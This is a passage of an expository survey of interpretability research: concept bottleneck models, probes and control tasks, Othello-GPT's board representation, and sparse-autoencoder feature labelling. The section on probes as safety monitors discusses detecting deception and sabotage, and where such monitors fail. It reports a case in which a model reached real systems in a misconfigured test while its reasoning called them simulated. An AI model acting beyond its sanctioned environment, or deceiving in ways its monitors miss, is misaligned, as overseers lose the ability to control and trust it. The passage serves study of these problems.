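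Joint training can hide a missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two are true, and left the third off the concept list. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case. Knowing the correct values of two concepts settles the answer half the time and otherwise leaves even odds, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model with two concepts reached 0.999. Its two concept units must have carried information about the missing concept, and each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75.

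When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to capture a concept missing from the list, the unit didn't consistently match that concept, and it sometimes carried information about the listed ones.

The more common solution is a *residual channel* (or side channel), a route from the input to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists it among the remedies for leakage, because the final predictor no longer needs to get extra information through the concept units. But it weakens the bottleneck's guarantee that the answer depends only on the named concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that with a side channel, nobody can cleanly intervene on one concept. If someone changes "wing colour" from black to red, the side channel still receives the pixels of a black wing.

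### Concept lists written by language models

Bottleneck models need training data annotated with concepts, and the annotations are expensive. Language models can now write the list of concepts and do the annotating. Some lists cover one narrow task, such as a set from ChatGPT for sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues needed a list broad enough for a general language model. They had a language model attach about 500 million free-form tags to 44 million short passages. They then clustered the tags, had a language model name each cluster, and removed duplicates, which left just over 33,000 concepts. A smaller model used this list to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

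Nine annotators reviewed a sample of 100 concepts, seeing only the words most typical of the passages tagged with each concept. In 55% of responses, they judged that the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17% that they were incoherent. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the language model's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fit the words, against 3.50 for names written by people. This is reasonable evidence that the names describe the clusters of text, but not that a unit trained on a concept tracks that concept and nothing else. The list also can't contain a distinction that the tagging model never put into words.

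### A language model with a concept module

Madsen and colleagues built this list into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that generates text by filling in masked words. Just before the output, its last activation *h* passes through a module that splits it into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is a weighted sum of directions for the 33,000 supervised concepts, and *u* is a weighted sum of directions for about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which have no labels. The residual *ε* is whatever remains. The score for each possible next word is a linear function of *h*, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept plus one from the residual.

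The decomposition is exact only because *ε* is defined as *h* − *k* − *u*, so the three parts add up to *h* even if the concepts contain nothing useful. Madsen and colleagues call the risk of such empty concepts "residual domination". They countered it by penalising the gap between *u* and what *k* leaves unexplained, and by randomly dropping the residual during training. To limit leakage, they began training with the labelled concept values in place of the model's own predictions, then phased out the labelled values.

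They report that the concepts supplied 85.1% of the next-word score after the main training run, 87.6% after a second stage and 89.3% after instruction tuning, measured by the size of each part's contribution. The residual supplied the rest, about 11% after instruction tuning. They also tried removing the residual, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

The 89% figure is a poor measure of how much of the output passes through named concepts, because it counts supervised and discovered concepts together. If a word's score gets 1 point from supervised concepts, 8 from discovered ones and 1 from the residual, the share is 90%. The share can also be high when contributions cancel. With +5 from supervised concepts, −5 from discovered ones and +1 from the residual, it is 10/11, or 91%, although the final score equals the residual's contribution. After the second training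 stage, the model uses at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts for each word, so most concepts in a full explanation can be ones that nobody named in advance.

Named and discovered concepts also overlap. Madsen and colleagues penalise linear dependence between *k* and *u*, but the dependence they measured rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. Even if linear dependence were low, *k* and *u* could still depend on each other in other ways, as Mahinpei and colleagues showed for concept whitening.

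The concept module's effect on performance is hard to isolate. Madsen and colleagues compared matched pairs of smaller models, with and without the module, and found that it made them less efficient at turning computing power into accuracy by a small amount that stayed constant with scale. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. That is about 10% below their mean, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and LLaMA3 8B averaged 55.4%. Some of the shortfall comes from mistakes unrelated to concepts, such as including too little code and mathematics in the training data.

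### Does imposing concepts settle the question?

Network Dissection and TCAV, described in the previous section, assume that a network represents a human concept somewhere. Koh and colleagues argue that if practitioners already reason with certain concepts, it is better to train a network on them than to hope to find them afterwards. They found that linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier got 9% of attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got 3% wrong. The concepts also made the models more robust to changes in background. When Koh and colleagues paired each species with one type of background in training and shuffled the pairs at test time, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of birds and the joint bottleneck 48%.

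Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. They define interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary, and one of their conditions is that a model's output should stay the same if its concepts do. For example, if a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should not change the label.

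Leakage again raises the question of whether the named concept is present in the network. Training can make a unit agree with human labels on the training data, but the unit may also carry other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's measured effect on the output would be correct, but its name would be misleading.

When a model has a residual, its concepts may not fully account for its predictions. In Steerling-8B, two passages with identical values for all 33,000 supervised concepts can lead to different next words, because the discovered concepts and the residual may differ. The model therefore fails Barbiero and colleagues' condition for a user who knows only the supervised names. Madsen and colleagues require only that the concepts account for some minimum share of the prediction and that the model report the rest.

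The case for imposing concepts is strongest for tasks like arthritis grading, where doctors define the answer largely in terms of the concepts and a designer can train the final predictor on the concepts' true values. Nobody has a comparable list of concepts for predicting arbitrary text. About three-quarters of the concepts in Steerling-8B were learned without names, so researchers have to work out what they mean after training, as they do with the features that sparse autoencoders extract from ordinary networks.

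## Probes: what can be read out and what the network uses

Researchers can look for a named concept in an ordinary network by training a probe for it, without changing how the network itself is trained. TCAV does this with photos of stripes, and researchers have also probed language models for grammar and AlphaZero for chess concepts.

A *linear probe* computes a score *s* = *w* · *a* + *b* from an activation *a*. Training adjusts the vector *w* and the number *b* to make *s* positive for inputs with a given property and negative for the rest, usually by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), where *y* is +1 for inputs labelled as having the property and −1 for the others. For an input labelled +1, the loss is about 0.05 when *s* is 3 and about 3.05 when *s* is −3. A *nonlinear probe* replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network.

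Suppose a probe for "car" on one layer of InceptionV1 is right about 95% of new photos. People might draw any of three conclusions from this:

- The property is *decodable*, meaning that the activation contains enough information to tell cars from other things.
- The network *represents* the property, meaning that the network has already worked it out and the probe only reads the result.
- The network *uses* the property, meaning that its output depends on it.

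A probe's accuracy directly supports only the claim that a concept can be read out of a network's activations, not the claim that the network uses it. Cars can also be decoded from raw pixels if the probe is as powerful as InceptionV1, but nobody would conclude that pixels represent cars.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to classify each word as one of 45 parts of speech. For a *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. If "dog" is assigned "verb", it counts as a verb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these assignments, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on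 the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy can also be misleading when comparing layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes.

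*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, while in real English it can be either, so the best strategy is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.5% on random labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe and not from the representation.

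Researchers can design a control for whatever shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another.

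A probe is selective if it does well on real labels and badly on random ones. This control rules out memorization, but not a correlated property. For example, a probe for "door" that actually reads the window signal would also be selective. The claim in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property is therefore too strong. Selectivity also can't show that the network uses the property, which requires an intervention.

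### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs far away, so working out the board position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

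In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of the GPT language model on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", and the network learned to predict the next one. It never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% afterward. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

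They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the rate of about 27% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, against about 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

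"Emergent World Representations" also tested whether a network trained to predict Othello moves uses the board state that a probe can read from its activations. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. On average, the predictions contained 0.12 errors (legal moves missed plus illegal moves included), against 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

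### Why "black or white" was the wrong question

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes a unit that was active on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so its predictions depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and reached 99.6% accuracy. Their linear probes for colour never got above 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours".

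The reason is simple arithmetic. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. If *c* is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then *c* = *m* × *p*:

| Disc belongs to | To move | *m* | *p* | *c* = *mp* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
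| Player to move | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activation contains a direction for *m* and another for *p*, but none for their product. A linear probe for colour then computes *s* = α*m* + β*p* + γ. The two black rows require α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0, and adding these gives γ > 0. The two white rows require α − β + γ < 0 and −α + β + γ < 0, which gives γ < 0. These results contradict each other, so no linear function of *m* and *p* always has the same sign as their product.

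A nonlinear probe can compute the product *mp*, because *mp* = |*m* + *p*| − 1 and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probe did something like this. If so, the probe decoded colour by computing it from two simpler features.

Two other results fit this explanation. If a linear probe is given only odd-numbered moves, *p* never changes, so colour is the same as ownership. Nanda found that such probes were nearly perfect, and that they worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once he flipped their output. The 75% accuracy also fits, because about 53% of squares are empty, and a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be right 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76% of the time.

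Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board without a nonlinear probe, by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 with no edit. An intervention can succeed even when the concept has the wrong name. Li and colleagues' earlier intervention could not have shown that "black" and "white" were the wrong names, because at any given move, turning a white disc black also changes its owner.

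Nanda and colleagues call the mistake "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious categories for someone watching a game, but "mine" and "yours" are ordinary words too. Othello was also an easy test, because the researchers knew the rules and could compute the right label for every square. Even so, researchers disagreed beforehand about the result. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation under the nonlinear one, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, expected the network to be genuinely nonlinear. If the network had relied on a grouping that nobody thought of, linear probes would have failed and nonlinear ones succeeded, just as they did with black and white.

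The board doesn't explain everything the network does, either. From about move 30, the network often computes the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules when few squares are left. Editing its representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions, so it probably uses both the board and simpler rules. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven larger language models on Othello and found that they also learned the board layout (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

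### Co-activation and functional role

The "mine" direction in the Othello network meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept. It responds when a disc belongs to the player to move (*co-activation*), and adding it to the activation changes the predicted moves (*functional role*). Freiesleben's example is the variable for mass in Newton's law of gravity, which increases with a body's mass and changes the predicted force. A probe tests only for co-activation.

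The evidence is mixed on whether networks learn human concepts. Engineers routinely reuse layers from one image classifier for a different task with little new data, which would not work if those layers had learned only quirks of the original photos. This shows that the features are general, but not that they correspond to human concepts. TCAV provides more direct evidence, such as a classifier whose "fire engine" score depends on the colour red. However, it can't test for concepts that nobody can illustrate with examples.

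Adversarial examples, such as the panda that a classifier labels "gibbon", provide the evidence on the other side. Freiesleben argues that they suggest networks use patterns people do not, and also show that networks can weigh features badly. Even if part of a panda's fur has a gibbon-like texture, the animal's shape should outweigh it. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. The evidence supports this modest claim, but it leaves open what share of any particular network's concepts are human.

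Freiesleben and König point out that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate, which a network in training doesn't have to do. This argument is stronger for image classifiers than for language models, which learn from text that people wrote to communicate.

A failed intervention doesn't prove that a network doesn't use a concept. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers of the Othello network before its predictions changed, possibly because later layers could still recover the original board from earlier ones. A researcher who edited only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the board.

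### Probes as safety monitors

Probes are attractive as monitors because they reuse activations the model already computes. Google has added them to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model does not put into words. Its linear probes read six layers of a language model and are trained on transcripts labelled by whether they contain falsehoods.

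A monitor like this assumes that the model represents deception, that the probe reads the right layers, and that what separates the training examples will also separate new cases. The third assumption is the hardest to check. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (*Caught in the Act*, 2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments written by language models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. They then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and trained a new probe on what remained, finding 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in others.

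One explanation is that the models represent many kinds of deception. Another is that the two sets of arguments also differ in tone or wording, and a probe can use each difference. We can't tell which is right from the number of directions. A monitor that learned tone could miss a lie told in a neutral voice.

Deception probes may have the same problem as the Othello colour probe. If a model's truth signal changes sign in negated sentences, a probe that reads one linear direction will fail. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests whether detecting deception takes more than one direction. One of the probes it compares separates truth from polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

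A program can compute the correct label for every square on an Othello board, but labeling deception requires knowing what the model takes to be true, which nobody can look up. Pierucci and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reached real computer systems during a misconfigured security test. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was real. Anthropic later cautioned against inferring what the model believed from that reasoning alone. It isn't clear whether a training set should label such a transcript as deceptive, mistaken or neither.

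The broader objection is that a monitor covers only the categories it was given. Pierucci and colleagues argue that an AI agent's actions could depend on an internal distinction that matches no familiar category like deception or power seeking. Nobody could train a probe for that distinction, because nobody could label the examples. They have not shown that any current model works this way. But the same limit applies to familiar concepts that nobody thought to include, so the objection doesn't depend on such distinctions existing.

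Known dangers are still worth detecting, and Pierucci and colleagues call the familiar categories "indispensable" for evaluation and governance. A probe that catches some lies is useful even if it misses other problems. An unfamiliar internal cause may also lead to a familiar act, such as a false statement, which a probe for falsehoods might still catch. This is a good reason to act on an alarm but a much weaker reason to trust a model when no alarm goes off, because the lack of an alarm shows only that the activations in the layers the probe reads did not resemble the labelled examples.

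## Automatic labels for features found without supervision

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so somebody has to think of the property first. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small model that learns, without labels, to rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few features from a large set. This produces thousands or millions of unnamed features. Researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one, which reintroduces human concepts.

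### Encoder, decoder and penalty

The *encoder* turns an activation *x* into a list of feature values, *f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*). The *decoder* uses that list to approximate the activation, *x̂* = *Df* + *c*. Each column of *D* is a direction in activation space, and *f*ᵢ measures how strongly feature *i* is present. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined an autoencoder for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9b. It expands activations with 3,584 entries into 16,384 feature values. In such models, usually fewer than 1% of the values are above zero for a given input.

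Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest values.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and every decoder direction has length 1. Two features along the axes can rebuild it with values 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with the value 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If the network often produces activations like this one, training will tend to give that direction its own feature. An autoencoder could recover the "car" direction that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog units in this way.

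This loss has no term for human concepts, so the method doesn't assume that any particular one is present. It does assume that features are linear directions in the chosen layer and that few are active at a time. The result also depends on how many features the researcher allows. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts that the AI company Anthropic found one "San Francisco" feature in an autoencoder with 1 million features, two with 4 million and eleven with 34 million.

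### The explanation loop

In 2023, OpenAI researchers (Bills and colleagues) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Most later work on autoencoder features follows the same loop:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show the most strongly activating passages to a language model, the *explainer*, and ask for a short phrase that describes what they have in common.
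3. Give only that phrase to a *simulator*, another language model, and have it predict the feature's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) of other passages.
4. Score the phrase by the correlation between predicted and true activations.

If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is about 0.97.

Human concepts enter at the second step, because the explainer has to describe the feature in a phrase. They also affect the score, because that phrase is the simulator's only information about the feature. A low score can mean that the explainer produced a bad phrase or that no short phrase describes the feature well.

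Scores in the 2023 study were mostly low. Only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) reached 0.8, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a sample of 400 of the study's neurons averaged 0.16. Neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that labels of autoencoder features score significantly higher than those of neurons, even when only the most active neurons on each token are counted.

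### Detection, fuzzing and intervention

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to predict the feature's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with the model Llama 3.1 70B would cost between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on the variant. They proposed cheaper tests that treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier.

In *detection*, the scorer reads the label and a whole passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. For the same number of features, detection cost $588 and fuzzing cost $676. Comparing the two scores can be useful because a label that identifies the right words but not the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

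Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted passages that activated the labelled features. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). So the scores that need little compute roughly track whether a label looks right to a person.

The labels also depend on which passages they are written from. Labels written from only the strongest activations were concise and specific, but worked less well on passages where the feature was weakly active. A test that uses only the strongest activations would not reveal this problem. Labels written from the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

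Some features make more sense in terms of what they cause. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes Gemma-2-9b produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. For such features, they propose *intervention scoring*. The network writes one text normally and one with the feature turned up, and the scorer estimates how likely the label is given each text. The score is the average of

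log *p*(label | steered text) − log *p*(label | normal text).

If steering raises the probability of "words about reputation" from 1% to 10%, the score is the natural log of 10, about 2.3. A strong enough intervention could force the network to repeat one word, which would be easy to describe, so scores are compared only between interventions that change the output by the same amount. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Some features that seem to have no good label may therefore have one that describes their effect on the output.

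Image models allow a more direct comparison with human concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match features to concepts that people annotated, and test the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. They find that larger autoencoders can match worse, and take this as a loss of interpretability. But a larger autoencoder could also be splitting an attribute into finer distinctions that the annotators had no reason to record, and a score based on human annotations can't separate these two explanations.

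### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested the labels using Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. One feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" worked well. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and increasing its activation made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

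Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin". It seems to track the token "coff". When Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as being about Morocco was similarly active on "morsel" and "morals".

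These labels are wrong, but the features are easy to name, since "words containing *coff*" is an accurate description. The explainer probably picked "coffee" because most passages that contain the token are about coffee, so a score may not reveal the mistake. If 95 of 100 activating passages were about coffee and five about coffins, a detection test of the label "coffee" would miss only those five. Catching the error requires passages chosen to distinguish the two hypotheses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, calls a feature description a hypothesis and asks for controls that fit the claim. For example, a feature for a grammatical pattern should still activate when the words change, a test that a feature for a word need not pass.

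Ronge and colleagues also found other labels that described features poorly. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on the word "coffee" alone, but was active on "cup of poison" and "drank poison". One labelled as being about climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but differed in what activated them and in the effects of steering them. The researchers also picked ten words to suit each of five coffee features in one layer, and found that the features were generally no more active on their own words than on those picked for the others. They chose their examples by hand, so the results show that bad labels are easy to find, but not how common they are.

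A label can also predict a feature's activations well but be wrong about what the feature does. According to Paulo and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that existing scores don't capture how well a label predicts the effect of changing a neuron. The critical survey separates three claims that a label such as "sentiment" could stand for: the feature predicts sentiment, steering it changes the sentiment of the output, or the model uses it when judging sentiment. Each claim needs its own test, as with probes.

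Steering doesn't settle whether a label is correct either. When Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature labelled as being about tennis, the sport the model named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer, and it changed to tennis only at twice the strength.

### Good scores for networks that learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the explanation loop to networks with random weights. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the larger models, fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random networks. A control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the procedure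 does not give high scores to every set of features.

A random network still computes different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can recover a feature for a single word, and the explainer can label that feature accurately. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose in later layers of trained networks, but in random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth in the same way.

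Features for single words are the easiest to name, so a high average score may come from the vocabulary of the human-written input text and show little about what training added. Heap and colleagues caution that autoencoders on trained networks may still capture much more. They found a larger gap between trained and random networks for small models, and they cite earlier work in which scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one.

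Chen found a different problem, in how the test items are constructed. Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts features and their labels, stores fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small. Most of the activating passages in these tests are 17-token windows centred on the feature's strongest activation. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the central token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

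Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the program's code. If the marks on non-activating passages fall at random positions instead, the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880 and its lead is no longer statistically clear. But a rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on their positions, and it reached an accuracy of 0.969.

The 2023 neuron data have a similar flaw, because each neuron's five most strongly activating passages come first in the file. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see this order, and Chen found no sign that the fuzzing scorers used the central token either, though few test items could have revealed it if they had. He also did not show that the scores rank features wrongly. When he cut passages at random positions to remove the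 cue, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using labels shuffled among features. So labels carry information, but an absolute score means little unless it is compared with the score of a rule that ignores the label.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variance in scores comes from choices made in setting up the scoring pipeline. A difference of a few points between two autoencoders may therefore be due more to how each team scored them than to the features.

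### Agents that test their own labels

An explainer given a single batch of passages can't test its label, so newer systems let a language model run experiments. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, an agent proposes a label and writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. The agent runs the passages through the network, scores the label on seven measures and revises it, for up to four rounds.

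One feature's original label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the agent found that informal French phrasing was what mattered. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" remained about equally good, and the agent reported that no single label fitted. Being able to report this is an improvement on a loop that always returns one phrase.

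The headline results are weaker evidence because, after four rounds, they compare four refined labels with one original. A refined label ranked above the original for about 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet (on only 60 features). If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. The agent also revises labels using the same measures that later rank them. A fairer test would compare only the final label with the original, on passages and measures the agent had not used.

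*From Input to Output* (2026) has an agent describe both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. Two researchers, who could not see the system's scores, checked the descriptions of 40 features. They judged whether the input and output sides were equivalent, shifted or broken, and rated how plausible the overall interpretation was. This check would catch some of the failures that Ronge and colleagues found. But plausibility is a human judgment, so a true but strange explanation could get a low rating.

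### Which features get a label, and which get shown

An explainer can only propose phrases that it can produce. If a feature is active on passages that share a property no phrase describes, the explainer still returns a phrase, perhaps a topic that many of the passages share. Using a person instead may not help much, because Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama and from Claude scored about as well as human-written ones. *DECODE* uses three different language models to label each feature and treats agreement between them as a sign of reliability, but Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree because they share the same biases. Models trained on similar text may also lack the same words.

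The choice of text also limits which features can be labeled. Using an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9b, Paulo and colleagues found that about 15% of the features in each layer were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left an explainer no examples from which to label them. The share fell to 1% on text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

Selection then favours features with good labels. Paulo and colleagues point out that inexpensive scoring makes it easy to filter out bad interpretations, which is sensible for someone who wants a usable catalogue. But the filter removes features that have no short description along with those the explainer got wrong. In the agent system from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, a user asks for features related to a category such as Spanish or mathematics, and a language model then screens the candidates. It keeps between 0.2%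 and 4.0% of them, and a reader sees only those.

Researchers choose examples in a similar way, often for good reasons. Ronge and colleagues needed a feature comparable to Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, so they looked for one with a clear meaning and a normal activation pattern, and found the good coffee feature. That example doesn't show that features in general match human concepts, because the researchers picked it for matching one. Random samples avoid this problem if researchers also report the features without good labels.

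### How many labels are reliable

*DECODE* gives the most direct estimate of how many features are well explained. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting the 16,384 features of one Gemma-2-9b autoencoder into categories. For each feature, they looked at 20 activating passages, three labels from different language models, and the labels' scores. They judged 51%, 46% and 45% of the features to be well explained.

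Each expert, however, gave a final category to only about 90 to 110 of the 16,384 features, and a small classifier trained on those judgments categorized the rest. As a check, one of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 233 of the features again. Kim, Lee and colleagues measured agreement with these new categories using macro-F1, which weights rare and common categories equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The experts scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier between 0.23 and 0.29. Most of the 233 features were difficult, because the system had steered the experts toward ambiguous cases, so the classifier may do better overall. Even so, "about half" is a rough estimate for one layer of one model.

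The check is probably more trustworthy than the scores alone. When Kim, Lee and colleagues sorted the features using only score thresholds, they put 58% of those the check had classed as noise into the well-explained category.

Some labeling errors appear only when two features are compared. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate, accurately labeled feature. The experts found few such pairs, affecting between 18 and 57 features.

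Most of the remaining features, between 43% and 46% of the total, went into a category called "noisy activation", meaning that their passages show no coherent pattern. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder and recommend retraining, which may well be right for many of these features. But the experts saw only 20 short passages, and they would also see no pattern if a feature tracked something people have no concept for. An expert can overlook even an ordinary pattern with the right label in front of them. One initially rejected the label "missing" for a feature because few passages seemed to fit, and only later noticed that they expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted".

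## Features that resist naming

The experts who sorted one Gemma autoencoder's features labeled almost half of them "noisy activation" because they saw no pattern. There are at least three possible explanations: the network may use a distinction that nobody has a concept for, the tool may hide an ordinary concept, or the feature may correspond to nothing the network uses. To claim that a feature represents a concept only machines have, a researcher has to rule out the other two explanations. Several promising candidates have failed this test once someone found a better description or a simpler cause.

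### No word, but a short description

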